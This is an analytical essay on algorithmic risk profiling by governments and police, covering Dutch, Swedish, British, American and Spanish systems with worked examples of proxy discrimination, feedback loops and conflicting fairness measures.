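The most direct cause is the use of a protected ground as an input, such as nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model. The Dutch foreign ministry also uses nationality to assess applications for short-stay visas. A profile with seven characteristics scores every application for the risk that the applicant will overstay, and officials examine the high-scoring ones more closely. Amnesty accepts that a state may need to know people's citizenship to decide whether they meet visa requirements, but argues that using it to calculate risk groups people by origin, which amounts to a distinction by race. Those affected include people from Suriname, a former Dutch colony.

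Deleting the input can leave much of the difference in selection rates in place. Suppose a city has 10,000 benefit claimants, of whom 2,000 belong to an ethnic minority. In both of the city's districts, 15 per cent of minority claims and 10 per cent of majority claims have recorded mistakes.

| District | Minority claimants | Majority claimants | Claims with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 (12.5 per cent) |
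| South | 400 | 6,400 | 700 (10.3 per cent) |

A model that includes ethnicity gives minority claimants a score of 0.15 and majority claimants 0.10. If the city checks everyone who scores above 0.12, it checks all the minority claimants and nobody else. The city then deletes the ethnicity column and retrains the model on district alone. Everyone in North now scores 0.125 and everyone in South 0.103, so the city checks everyone in North, which includes 80 per cent of minority claimants and 20 per cent of majority claimants.

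In this example, living in North raises the score only because more minority claimants live there, not because it makes anyone more likely to make a mistake. Deleting the column spared the 400 minority claimants in South from selection, but it added 1,600 majority claimants because they live in the same area as many minority claimants.

The city could delete the district as well, but a model with many inputs may still distinguish the groups without it. Suppose each of 11 facts, such as renting a home or working nights, is true of 60 per cent of the minority and 40 per cent of the majority. A guess at a person's group based on one of these facts will be right 60 per cent of the time. A guess based on what most of the 11 facts suggest will be right 75 per cent of the time, rising to 98 per cent with 101 such facts. This assumes that the facts are independent within each group. Real ones overlap,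 so the guesses would improve more slowly, but Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs.

A model uses these traces of ethnicity only as far as they help to predict the label, so they matter most when one group has more recorded mistakes or arrests than another.

### Why the records differ between groups

One reason some groups are selected more often is that officials have investigated them more closely, as Rotterdam did with young men in one neighbourhood.

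But groups can also differ in how often they make mistakes. Suppose every form has a 2 per cent chance of containing a mistake, whoever fills it in. People with steady pay report their income once a year, and people with irregular pay report it every month. Over a year, 2 per cent of the first group and 21.5 per cent of the second will make at least one mistake. If 40 per cent of migrants and 20 per cent of other claimants have irregular pay, about 10 per cent of migrants and 6 per cent of the others will make at least one. The migrants are just as careful, but more of them have irregular pay and so have to fill in more forms.

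Even a perfectly accurate model, or one trained on random checks, would select these migrants more often. Amnesty argues that differences in base rates can reflect discrimination elsewhere in society. That argument is strongest here, because no correction to the data would remove the difference. The agency could reduce it by changing its reporting rules, which would also prevent many of the mistakes.

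A high threshold can turn a small difference in average scores into a large relative difference in selection rates. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is higher by 0.3 standard deviations. If an agency checks everyone above the lower group's average, it will check 50 per cent of that group and 62 per cent of the other, a rate 1.2 times as high. If it sets the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above that average, it will check 0.6 per cent of the lower group and 1.4 per cent of the other, a rate more than twice as high. Agencies with few inspectors have to set very high thresholds, so they are particularly likely to magnify small differences.

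### Sweden's parental benefit model

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, began using machine learning in 2013 to choose which applicants to investigate. One of its models covered temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to look after a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking the agency about its models and received almost no information. They then obtained data from ISF, the agency's supervisory body, which had concluded in 2018 that the parental benefit model did not meet the standard of equal treatment.

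The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each had found a mistake in the application. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The journalists used the random cases to estimate how many of the roughly 978,000 applicants belonged to each group and how often each group made mistakes, then compared these estimates with the model's selections. The table shows how many times higher each figure was for the first group than for the second.

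| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people with no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | more than 1.5 | more than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | more than 3.3 | more than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | nearly 3 | more than 3 | 1.09 |

A person has a foreign background if they, or both of their parents, were born abroad. When the model flagged such a person, investigators found a mistake 1.2 times as often as when it flagged someone with a Swedish background. Part of the over-selection therefore probably reflected a real difference in how often the groups made mistakes, unless investigators checked these families more closely. But people with a foreign background made up a larger share of those the model flagged than of those who made mistakes in the random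 sample. The model selected only about 0.5 per cent of applicants, so its high threshold for selection may explain some of this gap.

The results for women are harder to defend. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more than 1.5 times as often and was right about them slightly less often. Lighthouse could not find out why, because the agency refused to disclose the model's code or inputs. The model may have given more weight to large overpayments and so selected more parents who claimed for many days, but this is a guess. The journalists also could not examine combinations such as women with a foreign background, and the agency refused to provide more recent data.

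Försäkringskassan did not dispute the design or findings of the analysis. It argued that people from some groups suffer no disadvantage when the model wrongly selects them more often, because an investigator always makes the final decision. This argument is weak because an investigation can itself do harm. Lighthouse Reports described parents who were left without money for essentials. Försäkringskassan also said that its models were more accurate than random selection and that risk-based checks were standard practice in banking, insurance and retail.

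The agency also pointed to widespread fraud, estimating that parents cheated it out of 800 million kronor a year. It based this on a random sample in which 20.2 per cent of applications included at least one wrongly paid day. The agency counted an application as fraud if it had two or more such days, without investigating intent. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a minimum of four days, the share would have been just over 6 per cent. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 of them to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

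Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse investigation. On 5 September, Försäkringskassan replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. Its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), does not rule on whether the model was lawful.

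Amnesty says the inquiry led to the system's shutdown. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports a different explanation from the agency, which said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI regulation. The agency also said it no longer planned to use the model because employers now report staff absences. An employer's record can show that a parent was at work on a day for which they claimed the benefit, so the agency has less need to guess from the parent's characteristics.

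Britain has less detailed evidence of the same problem. In February 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions assessed a machine learning system it used to vet Universal Credit payments. Computer Weekly reports that the department found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality.

### Gang lists and crime prediction in Britain

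Much of the inequality in the Gangs Matrix, the London police database that Amnesty's British section investigated in 2018, arose before anyone calculated a score. Officers decided whom to add without clear criteria. Amnesty found that, in many of their indicators, officers confused elements of urban youth culture with violent offending. The police did not formally tell people they were on the list, and there was no official way to challenge an entry. The police also shared the data with schools, job centres, housing associations and the Home Office.

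Amnesty reported in 2018 that 78 per cent of the people on the Matrix were Black, compared with 13 per cent of London's population and 27 per cent of the people whom the police held responsible for serious youth violence. The second comparison is more informative, although police records are an imperfect measure of who commits violence. Even by the police's own figures, differences in offending do not come close to explaining the make-up of the list.

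The Metropolitan Police defended the Matrix as a way to reduce gang violence and save young lives. In November 2018, Britain's Information Commissioner found that the force had broken data protection law in its use of the Matrix. In 2022, the force settled a legal challenge by accepting that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully. It stopped using the database in 2024.

In Manchester, Amnesty criticised a similar database called XCalibre. Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech* reports that, according to a 2016 study, 89 per cent of the people on it were from Black and minority ethnic backgrounds. Without a comparison like the one for London, this figure doesn't show how much of the imbalance came from how officers chose names.

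The XCalibre criticism appeared in "Automated Racism", Amnesty's 2025 report on British police forces. The report argued that crime prediction tools repeatedly direct the police towards Black people and poor neighbourhoods. When Amnesty International UK announced the report, it said that almost three-quarters of forces "attempt to predict crime by racially profiling communities". That claim goes further than the report's count, which measures how many forces use such tools but not how unequally each tool selects people.

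According to National Technology News' *UK police accused of using ‘racist’ prediction tools*, the National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the police use a "wide range of data" to decide how to tackle and prevent crime, and pointed to hotspot policing. Using many kinds of data does not answer the criticism if most of them record where the police have already been.

### A feedback loop in two districts

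In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac used data from Oakland, California, to simulate the kind of feedback loop Amnesty warns about. They applied the method behind PredPol, the software from the Los Angeles trial, to police records of drug crime. They then compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users, based on public health data. When the simulated police found more crime in the places they patrolled and added it to the records, the program kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the true pattern of drug crime.

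PredPol treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which can set off aftershocks nearby. Its published formula for the crime rate λ in area r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a boost for each earlier incident at time t_i. The size of the boost depends on θ, and ω determines how quickly it fades. The formula does not include race or income, but it counts recorded incidents as if they were crimes.

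As a simpler example of the loop, suppose a police force has one officer and two districts with equal crime. Each day, the officer patrols one district and has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime there. Because of past policing, the records start with 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second. The table shows the average result of three ways of choosing which district to patrol.

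| Rule for choosing the district | Records after 1,000 days | Records after 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded crime | 120 and 80 | 180 and 120 |
| Always the district with more recorded crime | 160 and 40 | 260 and 40 |
| Half the days in each | 110 and 90 | 160 and 140 |

Under the first rule, the first district keeps 60 per cent of the records, so the new data seem to confirm the old. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this rule as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball to choose a district and puts it back, adding another of the same colour if they discover a crime. Even if the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls depends on chance and on the starting numbers, so the force never learns from its records that the rates are equal.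 If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, the red share will usually settle somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent. If it starts with three red and two black, the share could end up almost anywhere.

Under the second rule, the officer never visits the second district, so the gap grows even though crime is equal in both districts. This rule is closer to PredPol, which sends officers to the areas with the highest predicted rates.

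Even under the first rule, a slight difference in crime rates can make patrols very uneven. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other, the second district will eventually get almost all the patrols, though its fair share would be about 52 per cent.

These results assume that all records come from patrols. Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the second district would get 54 per cent of patrols if such reports had half the weight in the data, and 62 per cent if they had a tenth. When crime rates are exactly equal, even a small weight for reports eventually brings patrols back to an even split, provided that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime.

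The loop is therefore much more dangerous for drug offences, which the police mostly discover themselves, than for burglaries, which victims usually report. It also depends on the force counting crimes without adjusting for how often it patrolled each district. In the first row of the table, the officer finds 60 crimes in 600 patrols of one district and 40 in 400 of the other, so dividing crimes by patrols would show that the rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues show that a force can prevent the runaway effect by correcting the data it feeds into the software, without changing the software. Patrols that deter crime would also weaken the loop, because the officer would find less crime in the district they visited most.

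Benefit checks can create the same feedback loop if an agency retrains its model on the cases the model selected. This is a serious fault, but an agency can design a system without it. Rotterdam ran this risk, while France's CNAF avoids it for now by training its model on random checks and keeping the model fixed.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues published a study that looked for racial bias in a real deployment rather than in a simulation. They analyzed arrests during the Los Angeles trial of predictive policing. The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the crime analyst's. Police made more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but those places also had more crime, and arrests there were no higher after the researchers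 adjusted for this.

The trial is useful evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but it doesn't show that either was unbiased. If analysts were already sending patrols disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would look no worse in this comparison. The trial also covered burglary and vehicle crime, where victims' reports weaken the feedback loop, and it was too short to show the effects of several years of retraining. Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, had an interest in the result.

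### Officers and caseworkers without a model

Banning the model will not end the inequality if officials using their own judgement select people just as unequally. Officials can discriminate without a model. In 2024, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland over the racial profiling of Mohamed Wa Baile, a Black Swiss citizen whom police had stopped for an identity check on his way to work.

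*Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, cites a study of people suspected of drug offences. The authorities dropped about 30 per cent of cases against suspects whose mothers were born in Africa or south-west Asia after concluding that no crime had taken place, compared with about 15 per cent for suspects whose mothers were born in the Nordic countries. This suggests that officers acted on weaker grounds when they suspected people in the first group. Other differences between the cases could explain part of the gap, although Riksrevisionen says that the studies it reviewed tried to control for such factors.

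Riksrevisionen concludes that minorities appear to get worse service, more refusals and more unjustified checks than the majority. The risk seems higher for people whose name or appearance sets them apart, such as Roma and people with origins in Africa or Asia.

The Swedish inspectorate for unemployment insurance (IAF) used descriptions of invented cases to test how the public employment service checks jobseekers. Unlike some other studies, IAF's *Likabehandling i kontrollfunktionen* (2023) found no differences between groups, according to Riksrevisionen. Officials may be more careful with an invented case than with a real one, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every caseworker discriminates.

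This research doesn't compare officials directly with a model. The Los Angeles trial did, and it found no significant difference in who was arrested. The 2018 simulation of bail decisions in New York was more favourable to the algorithm, and the economists estimated that it could also reduce racial disparities. But they simulated what a carefully designed algorithm could do, whereas the Swedish parental benefit model was actually used by an agency.

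The evidence therefore does not show whether people or models generally select more equally. Much depends on the model and on how much freedom officials have. Riksrevisionen finds some support in research for clear routines and standardised assessment tools that leave less room for arbitrary decisions. A risk score could be such a tool, but it could also apply the same bias to a million people, whereas the prejudices of individual caseworkers would vary.

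A model's selections are easier to audit than a caseworker's hunches, because an agency can run the model again and change one input at a time. Riksrevisionen found that the seven Swedish agencies it examined seldom looked for ethnic discrimination in their decisions on their own initiative, and could identify only two proven cases between 2015 and 2025. However, the public gains little from a model being easier to audit if the agency keeps it secret, as Försäkringskassan did.

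Amnesty says that profiling raises the same human rights problems whether or not a computer does it, so evidence of prejudiced officers does not contradict its argument. Given that evidence, "inherently" has to refer to judging people by group characteristics, with or without software. But the proposed ban covers only data-driven and rule-based systems. A government could comply by switching off its model and letting caseworkers follow their instincts, without reducing the inequality.

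Amnesty wants investigators to wait for concrete evidence about an individual instead. This would stop them from acting on many hunches as well as on risk scores, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough. The Swedish drug cases began with suspicion of a particular person, and that suspicion was unfounded twice as often for one group.

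## Whether fairness rules, random samples or human review can repair it

Instead of abandoning a model that selects one group more often than another, an agency can adjust it until the groups come out equal on some measure, test its criteria on a random sample, or rely on officials to correct the scores. Amnesty rejects all of these as repairs. "There is no technical way to fix societal issues," Alexander Laufer of Amnesty International (2026) said when the report came out.

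### What counts as equal treatment

Researchers measure fairness between groups in several ways. Selection rates are equal if an agency checks the same share of each group. Error rates are equal if innocent people in every group are equally likely to be checked, and guilty people in every group are equally likely to be missed. Precision is equal if checks are equally likely to find wrongdoing in every group.

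A dispute about COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, showed how these measures can conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were re-arrested, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

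Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were re-arrested. Northpointe was right about this measure, called precision, and ProPublica's finding about error rates was also correct.

Both can be right because the groups had different base rates. About 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were re-arrested. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the connection in a formula with four quantities:

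- p is the base rate, here the share of a group that is re-arrested.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of re-arrested people whom the tool failed to flag.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is another name for precision.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not re-arrested whom the tool wrongly flagged.

In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, gives the number of people it wrongly flags. Dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number of people who are not re-arrested, gives the false positive rate:

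FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are re-arrested. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who are not re-arrested, so its false positive rate is 40 per cent. In the second group, 300 people are re-arrested. The tool flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who are not re-arrested, so its false positive rate is about 17 per cent.

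A tool cannot have equal precision and equal false positive and false negative rates across groups unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. This follows from the definitions of those measures, so better software can't change it. The same limit applies to judges and caseworkers when they decide whom to detain or investigate, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to a model.

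The formula also does not show which kind of equality an agency should give up. In the example, an agency could aim for a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in both groups. Precision would then be 75 per cent in the first group and 56 per cent in the second, so flags would be wrong more often in the second group.

The formula also takes the base rates as given. If the difference in re-arrest rates between groups comes partly from policing, equal precision at predicting re-arrest is a poor defence of the tool. Training it to predict a different outcome might then help more than any adjustment to the error rates.

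Some gaps are not mathematically inevitable. For example, Sweden's parental benefit model selected innocent women more often than innocent men, even though women and men made mistakes equally often.

Amnesty International's more basic objection to fairness measures is that they can share out harm more equally without reducing it. In the example, the agency could equalise the false positive rates at 40 per cent by wrongly flagging another 160 people in the second group, and nobody would be better off. An agency that cares about harm has to look at how many innocent people it investigates as well as how they are divided between groups.

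### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them, spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

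The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

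The training data were weaker than the rest of the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, heard about the plan in autumn 2021. It persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

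The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model, with applicants divided by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
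| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

This choice made the problem look smaller. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants did about 30 per cent worse than Dutch ones. But among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The measures differ because officials had labelled about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be flagged wrongly. If officials had been too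 quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, their labels would also have hidden some of the model's wrong flags.

The first version of the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

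To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each of two groups, and officials labelled 60 people in the first group and 50 in the second as worth investigating. The city could count each of those 60 as 0.92 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.13, which would lower the first group's rate to 55 per cent. In the second group, counting each labelled person as 1.1 and everyone else as 0.9 would raise the rate to 55 per cent. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate signs of belonging to the first group with risk.

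In the city's tests, reweighting gave applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The formula rules out equality on every fairness measure at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off between fairness measures when it calls it mathematically guaranteed.

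Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off even if the totals for migrants looked fair. Suppose a model screens 100 migrant women, 100 migrant men, 100 non-migrant women and 100 non-migrant men, and flags 20 of the migrant women and 20 of the non-migrant men. It has flagged 10 per cent of women, men, migrants and non-migrants, so it passes separate fairness tests for sex and migrant status. Yet it has flagged 20 per cent of migrant women and no migrant men, a problem researchers call "fairness gerrymandering".

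An auditor can also test combinations of characteristics, but the groups soon become very small. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 combinations, and the city's live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, an average of about six per combination. At this scale, it is hard to dispute Amnesty's view that fairness measures handle overlapping disadvantages badly, though a national agency with millions of claimants could test many more combinations.

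### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city expressed confidence in the model. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Smart Check then screened real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The city wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not tested for.

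Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. The model was trained on data in which more than half of cases were worth investigating, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has offered as simple an explanation for the reversal of the bias.

Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the difference would be about 22 per cent. A model that treated women and men identically would still produce a gap at least that large in about 15 per cent of such pilots. The result might be clearer with the real counts, but in a pilot of this size, chance can easily look like bias or hide a bias that exists.

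The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the caseworker figures come from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The team wanted about another year to improve the model. By the time the project stopped, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

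Amnesty reasonably presents Smart Check as a failed attempt at an ethical algorithm. The city followed most expert advice, but a model that had passed its fairness test failed on new applicants. Other agencies should learn that a test on old data can't show how a model will treat future claimants.

The pilot is weaker evidence that nobody could build a fair model. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on cases that officials already suspected, used labels it knew were subjective, and set the threshold badly. An agency could avoid the first fault by training on random checks, as CNAF did. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have published few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use, so it is hard to know how typical Amsterdam's experience was.

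Amnesty's summary of the experiment also leaves out the caseworkers' bias. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### The Dutch student grant profile

Amsterdam relied on past investigations, but an agency can also check a random sample of people and see which characteristics correlate with breaking the rules. The Dutch disagreement about this method arose from DUO's checks on student grants.

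Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find students who claimed it while living at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the profile DUO used from 2012 to 2023. Its three simple rules gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived near their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way, without machine learning.

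In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about students whom DUO had accused of misusing the grant. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that reviews algorithms, 367 of the lawyers' 376 clients had a migration background. The figure was alarming, although the lawyers' clients were not a random sample of the students DUO checked. Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm* reported that the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told DUO to suspend the profile and select students only at random during an investigation.

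DUO commissioned that investigation from Algorithm Audit. Because of poor documentation, the auditors could not establish why DUO had chosen the three criteria. They then used hypothesis tests to check whether each criterion was linked to misuse of the grant.

A hypothesis test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in a sample. Suppose an agency checks 800 students at random and finds that 30 misused their grants. Of the 400 vocational students, 16 misused the grant, compared with 14 of the 400 university students. Most samples would contain a gap at least that large even if the type of education made no difference. Of the 200 students living near their parents, 18 misused the grant, compared with 12 of the 600 who lived further away. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 1,000 samples, so the agency could reasonably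 conclude that distance from parents is connected with misuse.

Algorithm Audit found no statistical support for using type of education or age. Distance from the parents had predictive value, but the auditors judged it inappropriate too because it was strongly correlated with migration background. The government accepted part of this reasoning in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament. It said that type of education was too weakly linked to misuse to be a justified criterion.

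A test can miss a real link between a criterion and misuse. In the example, even 800 checks found only 30 cases of misuse, so a modest link could go unnoticed. Requiring the agency to prove that a criterion works is still sensible, because students suffer if it doesn't.

The auditors at first had no hard figures on students' origins. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied five years of data on groups of students, and Algorithm Audit analysed it in an addendum. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the bias was stronger than the first investigation had suggested. The government apologised for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million for compensation.

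Privacy law often prevents agencies from recording ethnicity, which makes this kind of audit difficult. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a tool that looks for bias without ethnicity data. The software repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and searches for clusters that the profile flags unusually often. It sets aside part of the data to test whether a difference could be due to chance. When they applied it to DUO's data, the cluster flagged at the highest rate contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents.

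This result is modest because DUO's profile used those same characteristics to assign its scores. The tool found the people the rules had singled out, but the auditors needed Statistics Netherlands data to show that these people often had a non-European migration background. Holstege and colleagues present the tool only as a starting point for human experts.

### The dispute over random samples

Algorithm Audit has since written a public standard for profiling that allows welfare recipients to be profiled only under strict conditions. The standard requires an agency to show that a criterion is linked to the risk, and to reject criteria that are strong proxies for a prohibited ground of discrimination.

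Amnesty objects that Algorithm Audit should have disqualified DUO's criteria as soon as it found that nobody had documented the reasons for them. In Amnesty's view, testing the criteria afterwards helps an agency find a justification for choices it never justified at the time. Amnesty also argues that a random sample removes only the bias that comes from checking some people more than others, not inequalities in people's lives or in how officials decide what counts as misuse. Checking one variable at a time for strong proxies can also miss several weak proxies that together reveal a person's origin.

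When Amnesty asked for comment, Algorithm Audit replied that its standard also has a qualitative requirement, a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk, so that agencies do not confuse correlation with causation. Algorithm Audit accepts that every profiling characteristic is a proxy to some degree, and says that an agency must be able to objectively justify using it. Amnesty answers that the standard does not define that relationship further, or require agencies to rule out other explanations and set out a tested causal theory. Without such safeguards, it says, people should assume that a pattern in a random sample is spurious.

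That last step is too strong, because a pattern that recurs in a fresh random sample can help predict what checks will find, just as ice cream sales can help a lifeguard service predict when it will be needed. But a pattern's predictive value isn't enough to show that an agency may use it.

A causal theory would not settle whether a criterion is fair either, as distance from the parents shows. A student whose parents live near the college has less reason to move out, and can easily register at a friend's address while staying at home. This plausibly explains a link with misuse, but the criterion still directed checks towards students with a migration background. Algorithm Audit rejected it for that reason, and its method would therefore have eliminated all three of DUO's rules. In *Profiled without protection* (2024), Amnesty International also rejected the profile, which it called discriminatory,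 but by different reasoning. The two organisations disagree about whether some other profile could be acceptable.

Dutch authorities have continued to look for workable tests. In June 2026, the month of Amnesty's report, the research organisation TNO announced in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) that the national standards body, NEN, had published a guideline on profiling algorithms. TNO helped to write it. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), published in March, had already described work on the guideline, so it was not a reply to Amnesty.

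The Eindhoven report lists Dutch guidance such as a 2021 government handbook on non-discrimination, Amsterdam's 2022 fairness handbook and a national framework for algorithms, but finds that lawyers and data scientists often remain unsure how to use quantitative methods. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at the university, said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. But she called it a "difficult question" whether governments should stop using them for purposes such as fraud detection.

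### Officials who review the score

Having a person make the final decision, the usual defence of risk profiling, works only if officials notice when a score is wrong and are willing to overrule it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, can make both less likely.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. Officers answer questions about the case, including whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, and the system produces a risk level that determines how the police protect the woman. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her occasionally, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study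 found that officers kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

Eticas' *Audit of VioGen* (2024) treats this figure as evidence that the system is highly automated in practice, and argues that the law should require independent audits. The figure is more than a decade old, and it does not show whether officers deferred to the software or agreed with it because it was usually right. Either way, it limits how many mistakes they can have corrected. If the system was wrong in 10 per cent of cases, officers who changed 5 per cent of the results can have corrected at most half of its mistakes.

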